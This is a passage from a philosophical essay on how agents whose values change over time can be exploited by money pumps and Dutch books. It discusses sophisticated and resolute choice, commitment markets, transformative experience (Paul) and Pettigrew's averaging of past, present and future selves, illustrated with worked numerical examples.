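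This pump needs the stronger kind of backward induction, since the professor has to trust his later choices even after a refusal that he regards as irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson avoids the problem with a pump in which the professor pays at the start. The dean first offers to let him keep contract A for $20, with no further offers if he accepts. If he refuses, the dean offers him B on the same condition, but for free. If he refuses that too, he can choose between A and C. He would choose C at the last stage, so he would take B at the second, and since he prefers A less $20 to B, he pays at the first. The agent that paid 1 to cancel the dealer's visit was in a similar position.

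Persistence alone wouldn't help the art dealer exploit the agent that starts with the sculpture. If the agent refuses the painting today, the dealer can offer it again tomorrow, but by then the agent will prefer the sculpture. The professor, by contrast, is vulnerable because he always wants the next contract. An agent whose values change once is vulnerable to a persistent exploiter only if the later offer will appeal to its new values regardless of what the agent did earlier, as the second donation appealed to Hedden's nobleman.

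The same is true of changes in belief. Rabinowicz considers the usual diachronic Dutch book against an agent that violates Reflection. A bookie offers the agent two fair bets today and, if its credence shifts, a third bet that then seems fair to it. Together, the bets guarantee the agent a loss.

Maher's answer was to refuse today's two bets, but this works only if refusing stops the bookie from offering the third bet later. If he will offer it anyway, the agent knows that it will accept, whether or not it refuses the first two. Rabinowicz adds a small reward to each bet, which makes today's two slightly better than fair. The agent therefore takes them too, knowing that it will lose overall.

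Rabinowicz thinks that someone who expects to be brainwashed can have good grounds for violating Reflection, even though a persistent bookie can exploit them. He concludes that exploitability isn't enough to show that cyclic preferences are irrational either. But he notes that the cases differ, because the professor with cyclic preferences doesn't expect his preferences to get worse. An agent that foresees a change of values falls somewhere between the two. Like the person who expects brainwashing, it will be exploited because of a future state it doesn't now endorse, but it may have no grounds for calling that state a mistake.

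### Binding oneself, free and at a price

The owner of the painting could avoid paying the dealer if it had another way to stop itself from swapping tomorrow. Suppose it can sign a free document today that forbids it to part with the painting. It will then keep the painting, which is worth 10 by today's values and 4 by tomorrow's. Tomorrow the agent will wish it hadn't signed, but the outcome isn't dominated, because no alternative would have been better by both today's and tomorrow's values.

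If the document costs 1, the agent will still sign it and end up exactly as well off as if it had paid the dealer's cancellation fee. So binding itself prevents exploitation when doing so is free, but otherwise the agent loses the fee. This doesn't show that paying the fee is a mistake, because the agent has no better option that it can count on itself to carry out.

Whoever controls the means of binding the agent can charge the agent for it. The dealer can charge for protection from a threat that he created at no cost to himself. A lawyer who had nothing to do with the dealer's visit could charge up to 6 for the document. If several lawyers competed, the price would fall towards the cost of producing the document. Nobody would then make much profit from the agent, but it would still have paid for something it could have had for free if it had been able to rely on itself.

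A trader can also sell the agent a way out of its commitment. Suppose the agent pays one trader 1 for a lock on its painting, and another trader will sell it the key tomorrow for 5. Tomorrow the agent will buy the key, because the sculpture minus the price of the key (10 − 5) will be worth more to it than the painting (4). It will have spent 6 on a sculpture it could have had for free by doing nothing today. A sophisticated agent that knows about the key won't buy the lock, but that leaves it with no way to bind itself.

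In the lecture slides *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018), the economist David Laibson lists similar conditions for a market in commitment contracts to work. Buyers have to be sophisticated, since naive ones see no need for the product. Third parties must be unable to undo the contract. The contract has to allow for events that nobody can predict, which makes it complex. The risk of a mistake also has to be small, because an irreversible contract is dangerous to someone who has misjudged their future needs.

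An agent that controls whether its values change can also bind itself by avoiding the change. Suppose the agent's tastes will switch only if it attends a sculptor's class today. The class is enjoyable and adds 2 to the agent's total by either set of values. The dealer will offer the free swap tomorrow unless the agent pays him not to.

| What the agent does | Worth by its present values | Worth by the values the class would give it |
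|---|---|---|
| Skips the class and keeps the painting | 10 | 4 |
| Attends, pays a fee to cancel the swap | 12 − fee | 6 − fee |
| Attends, refuses the swap | 12 | 6 |
| Attends, accepts the swap | 6 | 12 |

A sophisticated agent knows that it can't rely on the third row. It attends and pays if the fee is less than 2, and skips the class if the fee is more than 2. Being able to avoid the change therefore partly protects it, because the dealer can now charge at most 2 instead of 6. But an agent that skips the class still ends up 2 worse off by both sets of values than if it had attended and kept the painting. Its sequence of choices is dominated although it has paid nobody. An agent may incur this kind of loss without an exploiter whenever it turns down a worthwhile experience for fear of what it would do afterwards.

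The same thing happens in everyday cases of temptation. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes someone who wants to watch one episode of a television show during a coffee break. Before the break, they rank one episode first, none second and two last. After the first episode, they will rank two first, one second and none last. A sophisticated viewer expects that they would watch the second episode after the first, so they don't start. They get a boring break, although at every moment they prefer one episode to none. The paper describes this as a form of commitment that involves an unnecessary sacrifice, because the viewer could have watched the first episode and resisted the second.

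### The case for resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen thinks that such losses are a reason to be resolute. A resolute agent looks at all the outcomes its plans could lead to, adopts a plan that leads to one of the best, and carries it out. If resolute, the viewer watches one episode, and the owner of the painting pays nothing and refuses the swap. The professor can turn down every offer, if he can pick a best outcome from his cyclic preferences, and the agent that violates Reflection can take today's two bets and refuse the third.

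McClennen recommends resolve when, at every point in time, the agent thinks the result is at least as good as what it would get by sophisticated choice. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the earlier values being the right ones. The owner of the painting meets this condition, because keeping the painting is worth 10 today and 4 tomorrow, while paying to cancel the visit is worth 9 and 3. Resolve benefits both the agent's earlier and later selves, as a deal between them would.

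David Gauthier starts from deals between different people. In an example that goes back to David Hume, two farmers would each like help with their harvest, and one farmer's crop ripens first. Once his crop is in, he has nothing to gain by helping his neighbour. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so both harvest alone and end up worse off than if they had helped each other. The first farmer would do better if he could sincerely promise to return the favour, but he can't if he always decides by asking what would be best for him at the time. Gauthier concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating by how well they serve us, and count an action as rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it.

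Gauthier's test for keeping a promise is whether the farmer will do better by keeping it than he would have done if he had never made one. The same test applies to a resolution. Tomorrow the owner of the painting can reason that without its resolution it would have paid the dealer 1 and would now have 3, the painting's value of 4 minus the payment. If it keeps the resolution, it will have the painting and the full 4. By Gauthier's test, it should therefore refuse the swap, even though the sculpture would be worth 10 to it.

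Rabinowicz accepts that resolute agents avoid exploitation, but denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute. People differ in how well they can control their later decisions, and they usually have more control over short periods than long ones. This ability is useful and improves with practice. But whether a decision is rational depends on what the agent believes and values at the time, so an agent without this control can still decide rationally each time. Rabinowicz recommends what he calls wise choice, which means considering only the plans that one expects to carry out if one adopts them. Someone with a strong will has more such plans to choose from, while someone who has none beyond what they would do anyway should choose as a sophisticated agent would.

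Rabinowicz illustrates this with a married couple who share their property but make decisions separately. Of three things they could own, x, y and z, the wife likes y best and z least, while the husband would rather have z than y. A trader can give her y for x, then give him z for y, then give her x for z, charging a little each time. The couple end up with x again and less money, although neither has cyclic preferences or has made an irrational choice. It would be good for them to coordinate, but we wouldn't call either of them irrational for failing to. Rabinowicz thinks the same is true of one person at different times.

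### Whether a plan outlives the values behind it

The comparison with a couple suits a change of values better than it suits the professor, who has the same preferences at the third meeting as he had at the first. By tomorrow, the owner of the painting will have lost the preference that made its plan attractive.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* argues that Gauthier's reasoning fails when preferences shift. Hume's farmer has the same preferences before and after the harvest, so there is one standard for judging his way of deliberating. The viewer's standard shifts along with their preferences. Before the break, they think the best way of deliberating is one that leads to a single episode, but after the first episode they think it is one that leads to two. Gauthier therefore has to specify which preferences he means when he says that resolve serves the viewer's preferences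 best.

Gauthier later suggested that tempted people still have the right preferences about more distant occasions. The viewer who now wants a second episode may still want to watch only one tomorrow. But a policy of resisting on every occasion except this one would serve the viewer's present preferences even better than always resisting, and the idea of serving one's ends doesn't rule it out. Gauthier's suggestion helps even less when the change of values is lasting, because the agent that has come to prefer the sculpture will want to accept similar swaps in future too.

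The paper raises a different problem for McClennen's deal between earlier and later selves. If the two selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything. It is like a farmer who returns from a rest to find that his neighbour has harvested half his field uninvited. He might return the favour out of kindness, but he made no promise. If the two selves are the same agent, then the agent has changed its mind, and there is no reason to honour an agreement with someone who no longer wants what was agreed. Similarly, if the neighbour came to dislike the farmer and preferred to harvest alone, it would be odd for the farmer to insist on helping.

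One response is that temptation doesn't change what people really want. The viewer may still want to get their work done while tempted, and just be briefly confused about it. Then they have an ordinary reason to stop after one episode, and don't need Gauthier's or McClennen's argument. This is plausible for a coffee break, since the viewer's old preference returns soon afterwards. It is less plausible for the nobleman, who will be a rightist for the rest of his life.

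The paper does allow for resolve in one kind of case. A person's underlying concerns may stay much the same but not determine how they should rank the options. Several rankings are then equally reasonable at every time, and the person may happen to drift from one to another. Sticking to the first ranking sacrifices nothing by the standard of those underlying concerns, and it avoids an outcome that is worse on every one of these rankings. An example might be someone who loves art in general and whose taste has shifted from painting to sculpture.

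Gustafsson makes similar objections in *Money-Pump Arguments*, where he distinguishes several ways of being resolute. Two matter especially for agents that can affect their own values. In the first, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences so that it prefers whatever the plan requires. In the second, adopting a plan makes the agent unable to do anything else. Gustafsson replies that either of these would be an extra option at the start of the decision tree, and that it could have drawbacks. If the drawbacks are serious enough, the agent won't take the option, and the original scheme still works. The first kind of resolve is also a choice-dependent value change. An agent that can make itself go on loving the painting avoids exploitation by preventing the change in its values, so it doesn't need to resist the sculpture tomorrow.

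An agent might instead care about sticking to its plans. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about this for its own sake, because the reasons for adopting the plan may no longer apply. This seems too strict. Many people value keeping their word, even to themselves, and someone could keep this value while their taste in art or politics changed. If keeping its word is worth more than 6 to the painting's owner tomorrow, the owner will refuse the swap without acting against its preferences. It can predict this today, so it has no reason to pay the dealer. But an agent can't rely on this protection if it might also stop valuing keeping its word.

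The owner of the painting could also avoid the loss, without any resolve tomorrow, by paying nothing today and letting its later self have the sculpture. That outcome is worth 4 by today's values and 10 by tomorrow's, so it isn't dominated either. McClennen asks the later self to give way, whereas here the earlier self does, and the two plans differ only in whose values they favour.

### Competition among traders

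The agent has so far dealt with one trader at a time, and economists have asked whether competition between traders would protect it. In Laibson's example, a naive consumer has 3 units of consumption for the first day, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. As in the earlier three-day example, the consumer always gives later days half the weight of the current one.

| | With a single trader | With competing traders |
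|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first day's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second day's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader profits from the consumer's change of mind, as the lone dealer did earlier, by making each offer only just good enough to accept, and the consumer ends up with less on all three days. Competing traders must offer the market price, at which a unit for the second day costs the same as a unit for the third. When trading with them, the consumer moves half a unit from the second day to the third, then moves it back, and loses nothing. A sophisticated consumer would also keep 3, 2 and 1 units when dealing with the single trader.

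Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that when a competitive market is in equilibrium, so that supply equals demand at the going prices, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. This holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour, even if they are badly mistaken. Selden and Wei set out the other assumptions. Consumers know current and future prices, which don't change from one period to the next. Their utility at any time is a sum of separate amounts for each period, although these amounts can change in any way when tastes change. More consumption in a period always adds to utility, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Because consumers always want more, consumption serves as a shared currency.

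The theorem depends on the condition that utility is a sum of separate amounts. Selden and Wei report a counterexample from Laibson and Yariv in which a consumer at first cares only about the third period. In the second period, their tastes will change so that the richer they are, the less they leave for the third. The consumer foresees this and does best by throwing some wealth away at the start, and competition doesn't prevent it. Gabrieli and Ghosal show that when consumers' preferences are inconsistent over time, the market may not have an equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't apply when there is none.

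Trading also has to be free of charge. The naive consumer who moves half a unit from one day to another and back would pay any fee twice and gain nothing. In an earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that Dutch books are plausible in markets with trading fees, but only when people misjudge their own future behaviour.

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem doesn't rule out dominated sequences. Laibson calculates that a sophisticated consumer who starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units over three days will end up with 3, 2 and 1 in a competitive market. The consumer has more on the first day than they began with, so this isn't a Dutch book, but on each of the three days they would rather have kept what they started with. On the first day, the extra half unit doesn't make up for losing half a unit on the third. On the second, they have the same amount for that day and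 less for the third, and on the third they have less. Refusing to trade on the first day wouldn't help, because they would trade on the second anyway. They need a way to bind themselves, which is hard to find when trading is easy.

The agent that owns the painting would be in a similar position if the town were full of dealers. No dealer could charge it for staying away tomorrow, because another would make the swap instead. The agent would keep its money and end up with the sculpture, which is not a dominated outcome. But it would also be unable to protect the painting, even if it had a good reason to.

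Competition protects an agent least when only one trader can supply what the agent wants. Laibson imagines someone who believes eating an apple will save their life. They would pay millions for one, but they can buy it at the same price as everyone else. If they believe only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows this, he can charge them as much as they can pay. Laibson's example is about a mistaken belief, but a new desire could have the same effect. Someone who joins a movement may come to want its leader's approval above all else, and only the leader can sell it.

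## Transformative choices and which values should decide

The sophisticated agents discussed so far judge every plan by their present values. That seems right for the potential addict, who doesn't want an addict's preferences. It is less obviously right for someone deciding whether to have a child, who may expect parenthood to change what they care about for the rest of their life. If they consult only their present values, they ignore the values they will have when they live with the decision.

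### Big decisions

Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, argues that decision theory works for medium-sized decisions in the way that Newtonian physics works for medium-sized objects, and that big personal decisions need separate treatment. By "opting" she means a choice with four features. It is likely to change the person's core beliefs and desires. It is impossible or prohibitively hard to reverse. The person knows both of these things when they choose. Afterward, they continue to measure their life against the option they turned down. One of her examples is Edward VIII's decision to leave the throne for the woman he loved.

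People can also change deeply without opting. Converts feel they have no choice, and come to see their old life as wrong. Drifters make a series of small decisions without noticing that together they amount to a big one. Ullmann-Margalit cites research on people who drifted into marriages, careers and even crime. A drifter is much like the myopic agent that took the art dealer's offers one at a time, and anyone who profits from where the drifter ends up can charge for each step. By the strict standard, this is exploitation only if the drifter foresaw where the steps led. But Ullmann-Margalit thinks some drifters deceive themselves about this, and it is hard to say whether they count as having foreseen it.

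Opting is a problem for decision theory because rational choice depends on a person's beliefs and desires, and opting replaces many of these at once. In ordinary learning, a person can calculate their new opinions from their old ones and the evidence. Ullmann-Margalit compares opting to the moment when the figure and background of a picture swap places. The person knows they will see things differently but can't work out how. She concludes that the usual idea of the best choice doesn't apply to opting, although a person may still choose reasonably. They might break the decision into small, reversible steps, for example by living with someone before marrying them or teaching for a term in a country before accepting a permanent post there.

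This advice is sensible as long as the trial doesn't itself change the values the person will use to judge it. If one lesson is enough to give the owner of the painting a sculptor's tastes, a trial lesson is no safer than the full course, and the school can afford to offer it for free.

### Not knowing what it will be like

Ullmann-Margalit combines two claims, that the person can't know what their new life will be like and that their values will change. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, separates them. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and they had no other way to find out. It is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. A first taste of Vegemite is usually only epistemically transformative. The overnight change in the art owner's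 tastes is only personally transformative, because the owner already knows everything about both works. Paul thinks having a first child is usually transformative in both ways.

Her argument about parenthood goes as follows:

1. Our culture expects people to decide whether to have a child by thinking about what it would be like for them.
2. To choose rationally on this basis, they must be able to put at least a rough value on what each option would be like.
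3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of their own before they have one.
4. Someone who doesn't know what an experience is like can't rationally put even a rough value on it.
5. So nobody can rationally choose on this basis to have a first child, or to remain childless.

For the third premise, Paul draws on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision, but she still learns something when she first sees red. Before leaving the room, she can't know whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Prospective parents are in the same position. Some feel joy when their child is born and others despair, and they can't find out which they will feel by babysitting a niece.

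These premises don't involve a change of values, so the argument would apply equally to a parent whose values stayed the same. Paul thinks the prospect of personal change makes the problem matter more, because the person can't rationally make a choice that will help determine who they become. She also notes that having a child might change a parent's preferences, so that the parent likes a life they would once have disliked. That possibility raises a separate question, which would remain even if the parent knew exactly what to expect.

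The first premise describes a custom, and Paul allows that people can choose rationally on other grounds, such as needing an heir or more farm workers. Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Paul argues that rules for choosing under ignorance don't get around it. A cautious diner can pick the dish whose worst outcome is least bad, but only because they can put a value on bad seafood. Someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes but doesn't know how intense either would be.

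If Paul is right, a prospective parent can't rationally put a price on parenthood, and this alone could cost them money. Suppose they trade a childless life with a cash bonus for a place on a fertility programme, and later trade the place for a childless life without the bonus. If they can't rank parenthood against either version of childlessness, neither trade goes against their preferences, but together the trades lose them the bonus. The loss would come from having no settled values for the options, not from a change in values.

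### Choosing to find out

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul proposes another basis for the decision. A person can ask whether they want to discover what parenthood is like and who they would become, instead of guessing how good it will be. They can rationally have a child if they want to find out, whether it goes well or badly, and can rationally remain childless if they would rather not.

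This gives the person something they can evaluate now, since they know how curious they are. But they have to set aside how good or bad the life itself will be, and few people would accept decades of misery to satisfy their curiosity. In practice they would want some assurance that misery was unlikely, which requires estimating the value of the life they were supposed to set aside.

A seller could charge such a person for bringing about a change, up to the value the person places on the discovery, but nobody could sell them the same discovery twice. Someone who craves novelty in general might pay for one transformation after another, but they would get what they paid for each time. Their sequence of choices would be dominated only if they could have made the same discoveries for less.

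Pettigrew rejects the fourth premise instead. He argues, as Randell (2023) explains in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, that decision theory can treat uncertainty about one's own future utilities the same way it treats uncertainty about the world. A person lists the utilities that parenthood might have for them and gives each a probability, using statistics and the testimony of parents. If there is a 50 percent chance that it will be worth 12, a 30 percent chance of 4 and a 20 percent chance of −10, its expected utility is 6 + 1.2 − 2 = 5.2, slightly better than a childless life worth 5. The person can make this comparison without knowing what a 12 feels like.

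Paul considers choosing by statistics and finds it unattractive. The evidence she reviews is mixed. Parents with children at home report lower life satisfaction on average by many measures. However, one study found that fathers were more satisfied than childless men, though mothers were not more satisfied than childless women. An individual can't reliably predict from this evidence which group they would join. Paul also finds it bizarre that Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy, should stay childless because of a survey.

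This objection is weaker than the original, because Sally now has a rational way to choose, even if it feels impersonal. Her longing for a child could also count as evidence if people who long for children tend to become happier parents, though Paul thought in 2015 that research on this was in its infancy. Pettigrew's reply seems to turn ignorance of the experience into ordinary uncertainty, which an exploiter who knows no more than the agent can't reliably profit from. However, the 12 in the calculation is what parenthood would be worth to the person once they were a parent, and the reply doesn't settle whether they should give it that value now.

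### Present, future and averaged values

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone deciding whether to adopt. They would now rather see their friends and help run an evening club for disabled adults than be a parent, but they know that adopting would make them prefer being a parent. They should not adopt according to their present values, but they should according to the values that adopting would give them.

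They might try to settle this by asking which of these preferences they would prefer to have. This works for some people. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less, which he could do by spending more time with his light-hearted friend Gail. For others, the preference about preferences changes too. In *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child and became boring just as he had feared, but he was happy and seemed to approve of his new self. As Pettigrew points out, someone like this still has to decide which of their preferences about preferences to use.

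Pettigrew's own answer is to take an average. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, in which the present self makes decisions on everyone's behalf. The utility of an outcome s for the collective is

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

where U₁ to Uₙ are the person's utility functions at different times and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1. A full description of s includes the values the person will have at each time, so different choices can bring different selves into the average. The person should choose the option a with the highest value of

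V(a) = Σ Pₐ(s) U(s)

Here Pₐ(s) is their present credence that s will come about if they choose a. Pettigrew averages utilities but not credences, because he thinks a rational person's present credences already take proper account of their past and future credences.

The weights are partly up to the person. Pettigrew thinks they can reasonably give more weight to selves who share more of their memories, beliefs and values. They may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices they benefit from. For example, a scientist who sacrificed years to the violin might owe that younger self a little consideration when a band invites them to join.

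His main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. Police work would leave her little room for self-direction, so she would find it frustrating with her present values. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and as a police officer she would come to value conformity more. These are the utilities Pettigrew uses to illustrate her choice:

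| | Past self | Present self | Future self in that job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police work | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation work | 6 | 6 | 6 |

On Aneri's present values, conservation work scores 6 and police work scores 2, so she should choose conservation. On the values each job would give her, police work scores 18 and conservation scores 6, so she should join the police. She should also join the police if the weights are equal, since police work then averages (2 + 2 + 18)/3 ≈ 7.3. If her future self has a weight of only 0.2, police work scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 18 = 5.2, which is less than conservation's 6, and she should choose conservation. The two jobs score the same when her future self has a weight of (6 − 2)/(18 − 2) = 1/4.

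This result depends largely on the 18. When Pettigrew first introduces Aneri, he says police work would suit her new values only very slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones. If we replace the 18 with 6.5, her future self needs a weight of almost 0.9 before she should join the police. Under his rule, then, a person should seldom choose a life they now dislike merely because they would get used to it.

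### Gladness and regret

Many people use their future values less formally, by asking whether they will be glad they made a choice. Someone who doesn't feel like going for a run may go because they know they will be glad they did. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) argues that this reasoning can go badly wrong, especially in decisions about having children.

Pettigrew gives a similar case. Deborah wants a baby and has a virus that will clear up in three months. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits, she will have a different child without this risk. She clearly ought to wait, even though if she conceives now she will love the child she has and be glad she didn't wait. Harman holds that love for a particular child can make it reasonable to be glad of a decision that was wrong.

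Pettigrew finds two mistakes in Deborah's reasoning. The first is that it ignores her present values, which strongly favour waiting. Her future self would be equally happy with either child, so her present preference should decide. This is awkward for anyone who would use only the values that the choice will produce, because those values give Deborah no reason to wait. Anyone who holds that view would need some other reason for her to wait, perhaps a moral one.

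The second mistake is to compare how much you will value the outcome you get with how much you will value the one you missed. Imagine a restaurant with two set menus, each starting with a pill that changes your tastes. The first pill makes you value lemon sorbet at 8 and chocolate ice cream at 10, and is followed by the sorbet. The second makes you value sorbet at −9 and ice cream at −7, and is followed by the ice cream. If you choose the first menu, you will wish you had ice cream, and if you choose the second, you will be glad you did. You should still choose the first, because eating something you value at 8 is better than eating something you value at −7. On Pettigrew's account, only the value you will place on the outcome you actually get matters. He therefore disagrees with Harman even about the run, since future gladness alone isn't a good enough reason to go.

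The same point applies to Cheragh, whose literary standards will rise if she writes her novel. Suppose writing the novel is worth 8 and not writing it is worth 4 by her present standards, and writing it is worth 1 and not writing it is worth 4 by the higher standards. She will regret either choice, because if she writes it she will judge by the higher standards (1 against 4), and if she doesn't she will still judge by her present ones (4 against 8). Under Pettigrew's rule this regret doesn't matter. With equal weights on her present and future selves, writing is worth (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5 and not writing is worth 4, so she should write. She should leave the novel unwritten only if her future self has a weight above 4/7.

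Bykvist reached a similar conclusion about the person who will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they don't. One of his main lessons is that it doesn't matter how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it.

An exploiter can profit from this kind of regret when the choice is reversible. Suppose a single person values being married at 8 and being single at 5, a married person values being married at 5 and being single at 8, and each wedding or divorce costs 1. Someone who follows their present values, ignoring how those values will change, will marry, divorce and marry again until their money runs out. After one wedding and one divorce they are single again with 2 less, which is worse by both sets of values. If they instead judge each life by the values they would have while leading it, marriage and single life are both worth 5, so they pay for neither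 a wedding nor a divorce.

Someone who uses Pettigrew's rule one decision at a time is in between. Once married, they compare staying with paying 1 to divorce. Divorce gains 3 by their present values and loses 3 by their past ones, and their future self is equally content either way. They will pay only if the present self's weight exceeds the past self's by more than 1/3. Giving weight to past values can therefore prevent a cycle, even though the past self no longer has anything to gain.

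### Problems with the average

The selves in the average depend on what the person chooses and on how things turn out, so the verdict can depend on how they describe their options. Suppose someone is considering adopting Sophie, who is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert. Today they value being her parent at 5 whichever she is, and they will always value staying childless at 5. If they adopt her, in five years their tastes will have adapted to her real temperament. They will then value having a child with that temperament at 10 and a child with the opposite one at −4. But they won't yet know her temperament, and won't realise that their own tastes are a clue to it.

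If the only outcome listed is "being Sophie's parent", the future self values it at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3. With equal weights, adopting is worth (5 + 3)/2 = 4, and the person should stay childless. If the list separates "parent of an introvert" from "parent of an extrovert", the future self values whichever one happens at 10. Adopting is then worth (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5, and the person should adopt. Someone who could be persuaded to switch from the first description to the second would pay up to 1 to get out of the adoption and then up to 2.5 to get back in.

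Pettigrew illustrates the problem with a longer version of Sophie's case, in which adopting is worth 2 under the broad description and 0 under the detailed one. His figures seem to conflict with his assumption that the parent obeys Reflection, because they include a one-in-three chance that the parent ends up certain of the wrong temperament. With probabilities that fit this assumption, adopting is worth 2 under both descriptions. His general proof still allows conflicts between descriptions, as when a person's tastes depend on facts they haven't yet learned.

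His solution uses a description so detailed that no past, present or possible future self would care about any further detail. In the simpler case, this means using the 7.5. Such a description removes the conflict, but the person has to know in advance everything they might ever come to care about. Ullmann-Margalit thinks people who are opting can't know this.

The average also requires every self's utilities to be on the same scale, just as averaging temperatures requires every reading to be in the same unit. If her future self's utility of 18 were only 9 on the scale Aneri uses today, her future self would need a weight of more than 4/7, rather than more than 1/4, before she should join the police.

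Pettigrew measures utilities with a standard method based on gambles. Someone gives the best outcome a utility of 10 and the worst a utility of 0. If they are indifferent between getting a third outcome for certain and a gamble with a 75 percent chance of the best outcome and a 25 percent chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 7.5. Randell objects that this method can't measure experiences whose value comes partly from their risk. A climber values reaching the summit of Everest partly because they might have failed. The method requires them to value the summit as a certainty, but a guaranteed summit is a different experience. Redescribing the outcome as "reaching the summit after a dangerous climb" doesn't help, because certain success still removes the danger.

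Randell thinks that many transformative choices are like this. New teachers risk becoming as jaded as some of their colleagues, and those who avoid this can take pride in having done so. This example is less convincing than the climber, since most new teachers would probably welcome a guarantee that they would go on caring about their students. Randell also accepts that the objection may apply to other experiences that involve risk, so it isn't specific to changes of value. But where it applies, it affects the numbers being averaged, so adjusting the weights won't answer it.

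Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that the rule gives little practical guidance, because almost any decision is the right one for some set of weights. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign the pledge to give part of his pension to charity, since his present self is closer to him than his retired self. Burri imagines Fernanda, who would now rather spend the money on quirky portraits but will want to give it to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks it would be reasonable for her to give more weight to her later values because they are morally better, which Pettigrew's rule allows only because it allows nearly everything.

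Yoaav Isaacs doubts that the person needs a compromise between selves. According to Randell, Isaacs holds that someone's present utilities can already include due concern for what they will want later, just as they can include concern for other people. On this view, Aneri should choose by her present values, but if she cares how satisfied she will be, her present utility for police work should be higher than 2.

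### What an exploiter could charge for

Each answer to which values should count leaves an agent open to a different kind of sale. Suppose the art owner has only the sculpture, which it now values at 4, and a hypnotist offers to make it value the sculpture at 10. Let f be the weight the owner gives to its future values and 1 − f the weight it gives to its present ones. The sculpture is then worth 4 without the hypnosis and 4(1 − f) + 10f with it, so the owner will pay up to 6f to be hypnotized.

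Suppose instead that the agent has the painting, its tastes are about to switch, and the dealer will offer his free swap tomorrow. The hypnotist offers to preserve its present tastes. If the agent accepts, it will keep a painting that it values at 10 on both days. If it refuses, it will take the swap tomorrow, as long as it then gives its new values more weight than its old ones. The agent values that sculpture today at 4(1 − f) + 10f, so it will pay the hypnotist up to 6(1 − f) to prevent the change in its tastes.

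| Whose values count | Most it pays to come to love what it has | Most it pays to prevent the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Present values only (f = 0) | 0 | 6 |
| Average with f = 1/4 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Values the choice produces (f = 1) | 6 | 0 |

The two prices always add up to 6, so no fixed weight protects the agent from both sales. Pettigrew recommends giving less weight to future selves whose values are further from one's own. He wants to avoid concluding that someone who could either reduce oppression in the world or learn to accept it should do whichever satisfies them more. An agent that follows Pettigrew's advice will pay less for contentment but more to stay as it is. He accepts that some weightings make a person exploitable, but denies that they are therefore irrational.

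Both payments meet the strict standard for exploitation. An agent that pays 5 to love its sculpture ends up with the sculpture and 5 less money, an outcome worth −1 by its old values and 5 by its new ones. If it had refused, it would have had the same sculpture without paying, an outcome worth 4 and 10 respectively. An agent that pays to prevent the switch could have kept both the painting and its money by refusing the swap.

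An agent that counts its future values could reply that it bought a life in which it loves what it has. The strict standard does not count this as a benefit, because it compares outcomes by one set of values at a time. The agent's old and new values both rank having the sculpture and the money above having the sculpture without the money, but neither ranking includes how well the agent's values will suit its circumstances. Whether the agent got anything from the hypnotist for its money therefore depends on whether one can compare satisfaction across different sets of values, as Pettigrew's average requires.

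The case is easier when the agent cares about its own values for their own sake. Giang wants to be less serious, and after spending time with Gail he would probably still be glad of the change. If he pays her train fare, he gets something he wants under both his old and new values. His sequence of choices is dominated only if Gail would have come anyway.

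## Whether being exploitable is irrational

Several of the agents so far foresaw every offer and every change in their values, and still paid for things they could have had for free. Many philosophers treat a loss like this as proof of irrationality. Their argument goes as follows:

1. In some situations, an agent with these values and this way of choosing would knowingly make a dominated series of choices.
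2. A rational agent would never do so.
3. So either the agent's values or its way of choosing is irrational.

Gustafsson relies on arguments of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He finds them compelling for three axioms of expected utility theory and nearly compelling for a fourth.

Even if both premises are true, the fault could lie in either the values or the way of choosing. An attitude can also do predictable harm without being irrational. Hedden cites research suggesting that overrating their own talents keeps people happy, motivated and successful, but it doesn't follow that people who judge their talents accurately are irrational.

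### Deciding one offer at a time

Rabinowicz (2014) argues in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that these schemes work only on agents that decide about each offer separately. If an agent considers the offers as a package, can do arithmetic, and prefers to be better off, it won't choose a package that is certain to leave it worse off. The painting's owner, choosing today among complete plans, would keep both its painting and its money.

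The same is true of bets that a bookie offers all at once. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails will pay 1.50 for two tickets that together return 1, but only if they judge each ticket by itself. Rabinowicz argues that they can like each ticket and refuse the pair without contradicting themselves, because a package need not be worth the sum of its parts. For example, a knife is more useful than a fork, but a knife and fork together are more useful than two knives.

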